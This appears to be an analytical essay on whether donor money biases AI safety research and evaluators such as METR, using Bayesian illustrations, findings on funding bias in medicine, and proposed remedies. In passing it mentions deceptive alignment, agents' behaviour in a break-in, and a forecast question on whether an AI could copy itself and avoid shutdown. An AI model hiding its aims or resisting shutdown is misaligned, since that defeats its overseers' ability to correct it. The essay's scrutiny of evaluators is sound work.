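The sharpest criticism of Public First Action's secrecy came from inside the AI safety community. Transformer pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first priority for AI policy, and that its attacks on Leading the Future lose much of their force while it hides its own donors. Transformer depends on money from Coefficient Giving, but this evidently didn't stop it from embarrassing an organisation on its own side. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* commits it to disclosing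 its financial ties when it writes about its funders, and bars staff from holding shares in the companies they cover. It doesn't require reporters to disclose friendships, which must be common in a field this small.

Cohen replied that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". It is, and Transformer also concedes that an AI model's hidden dangers and a campaign's hidden donors aren't equally serious. But AI companies could also say that most of the practices safety groups want them to give up are standard. The law allows but doesn't require Public First Action to keep its donors' names private, so the group could publish the names of those who agree.

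## When a funding tie is evidence of bias

Whether a funding tie should change anyone's mind about a claim depends on what effect the money had and whether people can check the claim without trusting whoever makes it. Even if Public First Action named its donors, readers would still have to decide what the names meant. Critics of AI safety organisations often stop once they have traced a warning to a billionaire who fears AI, while defenders often reply that only the argument matters.

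### What donors can change, and how it would show

A donor can bias a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree. They would have held their views before the grants and would keep them afterwards. This seems to be common in AI safety. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had been on the effective altruism forum since 2014, according to The Stanford Review. Even if everyone is honest, the public will hear more from people who share the donors' opinions than their numbers among experts would justify. In 2023, before the industry began spending heavily on politics, the economist Robin Hanson told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that plenty of technologists disagreed but "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position".

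If donors also choose the questions, researchers will shift towards the donors' subjects as the money arrives, though each study may still be sound. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophes, explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant from that funder, in 2016, and that none of the money was for existential risks. Both accounts could be true, since an institution can keep its old subject and start describing it in more catastrophic terms. Anyone could test this by comparing the center's papers from before and after 2016.

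An applicant who fails to interest the main funder may have no other source of money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter investigation, quotes the founder of an AI safety platform describing the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, so he had a grievance, but his description fits the grant totals.

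It is harder to find out whether money discourages criticism, because the evidence would be articles that nobody wrote. One sign would be people saying things anonymously, or after leaving the field, that they wouldn't say under their own names while working in it. Besides the researcher who feared losing funding, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes one who wanted anonymity to avoid "blowback" from funders. Two biosecurity researchers who feared retaliation from groups that fund their organisations also said they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise biological risks, an opinion policymakers would want to hear from a named expert. Some of the four descriptions may refer to the same person, and fear of retaliation isn't evidence that any funder has retaliated. But if people stay quiet because they are afraid, the public doesn't hear their views, even if the funder means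 well.

Finally, a donor may alter the results, or a grantee may alter them to please a donor. This would leave the clearest evidence, such as experiments that other teams can't repeat, outcomes that differ from those in the original plan, or a contract that lets the funder block publication. None of the critics discussed here has produced a case in which a philanthropic donor changed an AI safety group's findings. The closest case is the veto that an AI company held over METR.

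There is good evidence that donors select people and topics, some evidence that they discourage criticism, and very little evidence that they alter results. Critics who call research "bought" are usually alleging that donors altered the results, but the evidence they cite shows only that donors selected the people and topics.

### How far to discount a warning

Funding doesn't make an argument invalid. If a researcher publishes a proof or a repeatable experiment, others can check the steps or try to reproduce the result, and once they have, her salary is irrelevant. But when an expert says that AI may well kill everyone, a listener who can't follow the reasons is relying on her judgement and needs to know what else might have led her to say it.

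A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain risk is real. A neutral expert would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the risk is real after a warning is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent.

A biased expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.6 if it weren't. After her warning, the chance that the risk is real is 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14 per cent. Her warning is still evidence, but much weaker. The table also includes an expert with the opposite bias, who prefers to reassure people.

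| Illustrative expert | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Biased towards alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Biased towards reassurance | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |

People are most believable when they say something that doesn't suit them. With these numbers, the alarmist's reassurance is as credible as the neutral expert's, and a warning from the expert who prefers to reassure is as credible as the neutral expert's warning.

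The important number is the 0.6, the chance that the biased expert would raise the alarm when nothing is wrong. If it were 0.3, her warning would raise belief to 25 per cent, a little less than the neutral expert's would. A funding tie gives critics a reason to suspect that the number is high, but they need evidence beyond the grant record to show how high it is.

It also matters whether experts are repeating one another. Ten biased experts who reached their opinions separately would together raise belief from 10 per cent to about 87 per cent. If nine of them were only repeating the tenth, belief should stay at 14 per cent. In a field with one dominant donor, readers can't easily tell repetition from independent agreement.

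Even experimental results usually need a little trust at first, because most readers never repeat an experiment and can't see the ones a laboratory chose not to publish. Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji complained to Politico about a study by Open Philanthropy grantees which suggested that chatbots could help people develop biological weapons. She said the information was all on Google. An experiment can test that objection, whoever funds it, by giving one group a chatbot and another only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, made this comparison and found no statistically significant difference between the plans the two groups produced. RAND had taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. The result applied only to the models of the time, but one would not expect it from a think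 tank that simply reported whatever its donor feared.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied funding bias for decades and have thousands of trials to draw on. The best summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review combined papers that compared manufacturer-funded trials of drugs and devices with trials funded by others.

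Trials paid for by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the manufacturers' trials would. For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so these trials do not show whether sponsorship made a difference. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often.

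The manufacturers' trials did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as assigning patients at random, and they did better on blinding, which means concealing who gets which treatment. The bias probably came from elsewhere, for instance from comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or from not publishing disappointing results. A company can get the answer it wants from a well-run trial by choosing the question. This is a reason to take the donors' choice of subjects in AI safety seriously as a possible source of bias, even though nobody has caught them altering results.

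In the made-up example, if the risk has a 10 per cent chance of being real, the biased expert warns 2.4 times as often as the neutral one. That is a far stronger bias than Lundh and colleagues found among companies testing their own products. Someone who dismisses everything an effective altruist donor has paid for is assuming an even stronger bias.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company sells the drug, whereas most AI safety donors aren't selling anything that a frightening report would help them sell. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are possible exceptions because they invested in Anthropic. Drug trials also measure outcomes that researchers can define in advance, such as how many patients died, while nobody can yet check whether a forecast of extinction was right. Without that check, people may be more biased about AI than about drugs. There is also no collection of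 similar AI studies with different funders to compare, so any claim about the size of funding bias in AI safety is a guess, including the claim that it is small.

### From the donors to the 2026 slowdown

The Stanford Review presents the events from July to September 2026 as a connected series. In its account, donors funded organisations, the organisations supported an open letter and investigated the Hugging Face break-in, politicians and a departing employee took up the cause, and Dario Amodei completed the campaign with his essay. To show that effective altruists planned this in advance, the Review needs to establish every connection in the series.

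The Stanford Review is partly wrong about one link. It states that Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which support Encode AI. He is the fund's main donor and one of the institute's co-founders, but the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have led the institute. The mistake makes it look as if one man controls both funders. Encode AI does take money from both, so the funding tie remains.

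The evidence of bias is thinner for Guidelight AI Standards, the other nonprofit that helped with the employees' letter. Its chief executive, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and The Stanford Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But FTX had collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is an unlikely place to find people who want to slow AI development.

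The Stanford Review doesn't mention that Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) does, and cites his career as an example of how close evaluators are to the AI industry as well as to effective altruist charities. Someone who has worked inside OpenAI might want to slow it down because of what he saw there, and Hedley's career fits that explanation at least as well as The Stanford Review's.

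The ties behind the investigation of the break-in are stronger. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three authors, used to work at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that published the investigation. Readers should know this when they read the parts that depend on the authors' judgement, such as how worrying the agents' behaviour was. The Stanford Review also mentions that Redwood's founder once dated someone convicted over FTX, but that has no bearing on the investigation.

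The politicians' link rests on campaign donations. The Stanford Review found that Anthropic ranked second among the contributors to Ted Lieu's campaign committee, and first for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an amended AI bill on the same day as Lieu's. American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings count money from employees or from a company's political action committee. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so somebody had probably prepared for an AI incident, but that doesn't show that anyone staged a campaign around this one. Lieu also hadn't been easy to persuade in 2023, when Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged him at a Capitol Hill screening to restrict open-source AI and he was noncommittal.

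The case for funding bias is weakest for the employees' letter. More than a thousand people signed it while receiving salaries, and often shares, from the companies they wanted to slow down. Two small nonprofits helped to organise it, but that doesn't explain why so many people signed against their own financial interest.

A long chain of claims is also less likely to be true than it seems. If each of five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 33 per cent chance. A simpler explanation is that a real break-in alarmed people who were already worried and mostly knew one another, and they helped each other respond. Both explanations predict forum accounts, shared donors and a burst of activity in late July. Only a premeditated campaign would have left plans dated before the break-in, or messages in which a funder discussed Jacob Coxon's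 resignation before it happened, and The Stanford Review has published neither.

### METR and the Anthropic shares

The claim that Anthropic's evaluators depend on its investors comes from a post on X by Kevin Bass on 14 September 2026. Two days earlier, Amodei had proposed METR as an evaluator with employee-like access. Bass (2026) argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares were worth over $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio of his foundation, Good Ventures. Because Good Ventures was the "overwhelming funder" of the whole network, he argued, METR couldn't afford to let Anthropic fail. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

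Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that the post drew nearly 5 million views and that Protos had not checked whether it was true. The article does contain much of the information needed to check it. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May. A 0.8 per cent holding would be worth about $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the top of the range.

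It is less clear where the shares are held. Forbes reported that they were in an unnamed nonprofit vehicle, and Moskovitz says that they are "entirely in our foundation". The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures shows $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments together. If Good Ventures holds the shares and the filing dates from before most of their rise in value, they would now make up a little under half of its portfolio. Bass's "majority" is therefore possible but unproven.

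The next link fails because METR's published list of main supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but METR later sought other donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments within six months. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so it isn't literally on Anthropic's payroll, though it does use large amounts of free computing from these companies.

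But Bass missed a better argument, which is that some of METR's money probably comes from people who will be richer if Anthropic does well. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic too. METR doesn't list amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether losing these donors would hurt, but it has so many others that it would probably survive.

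METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for money, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. But METR takes money from pooled funds such as Longview's, so an Anthropic employee's money could still reach it if the employee gave to a pooled fund without directing where the money went. This will matter more if Anthropic's staff give away as much as people expect.

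### Access, friends and a right of veto

Even an evaluator with ideal donors needs the company's permission to do its work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, mainly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. These ties seem more likely to soften a report than shares held by a donor several steps removed from the evaluator, because an evaluator sees her friends every day.

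METR has not always claimed to be a check of this kind. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work with their developers was informal and under nondisclosure agreements.

METR's published work since then is the best evidence of whether it goes easy on Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even an answer from someone who thought the chance was 45 per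 cent would have looked reassuring.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that one of the five had never directly said so. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science.

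An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would probably not have published this, and one that wanted to spread alarm would not have agreed that the risk was very low. Bass accuses METR and its network of both, so his theory is hard to test because almost any result would seem to confirm it.

METR discloses in an appendix to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use it and redacted nothing. But under such a veto, readers see only the reviews a company allows, and an evaluator may soften a draft to get it approved. METR reduced these risks in two ways. It had permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. It also published both its original review and a milder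 version that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, and advised people to read the original. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator who needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building depends on it operationally.

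Other evaluators have made different compromises. Apollo Research generally charges the companies whose models it tests the market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids payment that depends on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. Ordinary auditors work in much the same way and have the same weakness, since a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that SaferAI, which grades companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which suggests that any favouritism is limited.

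### Belief before money

Defenders of the field can accept most of this and still reply that people's worry about AI came first and attracted the grants. To show that money had changed anyone's opinion, critics would need to find people who became more worried after receiving a grant, or less worried after losing one.

People these donors don't fund also worry about AI. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had not thought much about the risks of advanced AI, so they are unlikely to have depended on grants to study them. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google so that he could speak freely about them. Worried staff at the AI companies have their own incentives, but these differ from the ones David Sacks alleges.

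Grantees also publish things that don't suit the donors. Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money, yet the institute reported superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI, which critics of the field like to quote. In 2023 Open Philanthropy itself ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One prize went to "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", which argues that AI systems are very unlikely to hide their aims from the people training them. A donor that wanted only alarming conclusions would not have paid for such prizes, though they are small next to hundreds of millions in grants, and a funder can reward a good objection without changing what it funds.

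This reply works well against the accusation that funders bought people's opinions. It doesn't answer the complaint that funders decided whose opinions the public hears, because they can still choose which sincere people to support.

### The same test for the industry's side

Anyone who discounts a warning from a Coefficient Giving grantee should also discount a reassurance from a critic paid by the AI industry. In the illustrative table, a neutral expert's reassurance lowers belief in the risk from 10 per cent to 3, while one from someone biased towards reassurance lowers it only to 7.

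Industry money also goes to people who are likely to agree with the funder. Leading the Future backs candidates who are likely to oppose strict rules, just as Public First Action backs those who favour them. There is stronger evidence that industry money influences what people say than critics have found for safety funding. The agency working for Build American AI reportedly told influencers what opinions to express as well as paying them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. That threat was in writing, which makes it stronger evidence than the fear of losing grants among Politico's anonymous researchers. OpenAI dropped the practice after Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox.

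Financial interests don't make the industry's arguments wrong. If a start-up investor says a bill would outlaw harmless models, anyone can check that against the bill's text. Sacks's claim that donors turned Americans against AI fails because of the polling evidence, and it would fail even if he had never invested in a technology company. His interests are a good reason to check the claim against the polls rather than take his word for it. Not every critic of AI safety organisations has industry money, and nobody should assume that a particular critic does just because their argument helps the industry.

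### What would reduce the problem

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's *Support us* itemises its grants from Coefficient Giving and states that it also receives money from AI companies such as Google. A reader who knows this can at least ask whether a given report would please one of these funders. But she still can't tell how much to discount the report, and disclosures usually name the donor without mentioning what the donor owns.

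The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the standard lets donors keep stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. Its employment rules also miss people who recently left the company they are evaluating or have a job offer from it. This second gap is more urgent, because an evaluator considering a job offer from the company she is testing has a much more direct conflict than one whose donor's foundation owns shares in it. A longer list of questions would close that gap. But as Bak-Coleman also points out, no list of questions would stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. To remove that worry, a government would have to give evaluators a legal right to get access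 and to publish their findings.

A group with several funders can more easily survive offending one of them. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024. The drop may only reflect when it recorded its large grants, and it kept working by using up its savings, but few organisations would be comfortable annoying a donor that large. Having several funders does less to broaden a group's choice of people and questions if they all share an outlook. Five donors who met through effective altruism would protect a group's budget but do little to widen its range of opinion. Money from governments, or from foundations with no history in the field, would do more, which is why Pew and Packard add more to METR's credibility than another effective altruist donor would.

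Preregistration, in which researchers publish their questions and methods before collecting data, makes it hard to alter an analysis to suit a donor. AI Impacts preregistered its 2023 survey. Preregistration doesn't stop donors from influencing the choice of question, which seems to be where most of their influence lies. A public register would usefully extend the practice to evaluations. If every evaluator announced each review when it began, as METR was allowed to, people could count the reviews that were never published.

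The most promising remedy is to have opponents design a study together, as Daniel Colson and Dean Ball did for their poll on SB 1047. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on the question of extinction in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

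The project failed nearly completely to produce agreement, but its result is informative about bias. Over several weeks, in a project run by an institute that depends on Coefficient Giving, the sceptics heard the best arguments that worried experts could offer, and the worried group heard the best replies. Both groups barely changed their views. If the disagreement were mainly a product of one side's funding or the other side's ignorance, more of it should have disappeared.

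The two groups also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would have closed only a small part of the gap, and only if the sceptics trusted the evaluator.
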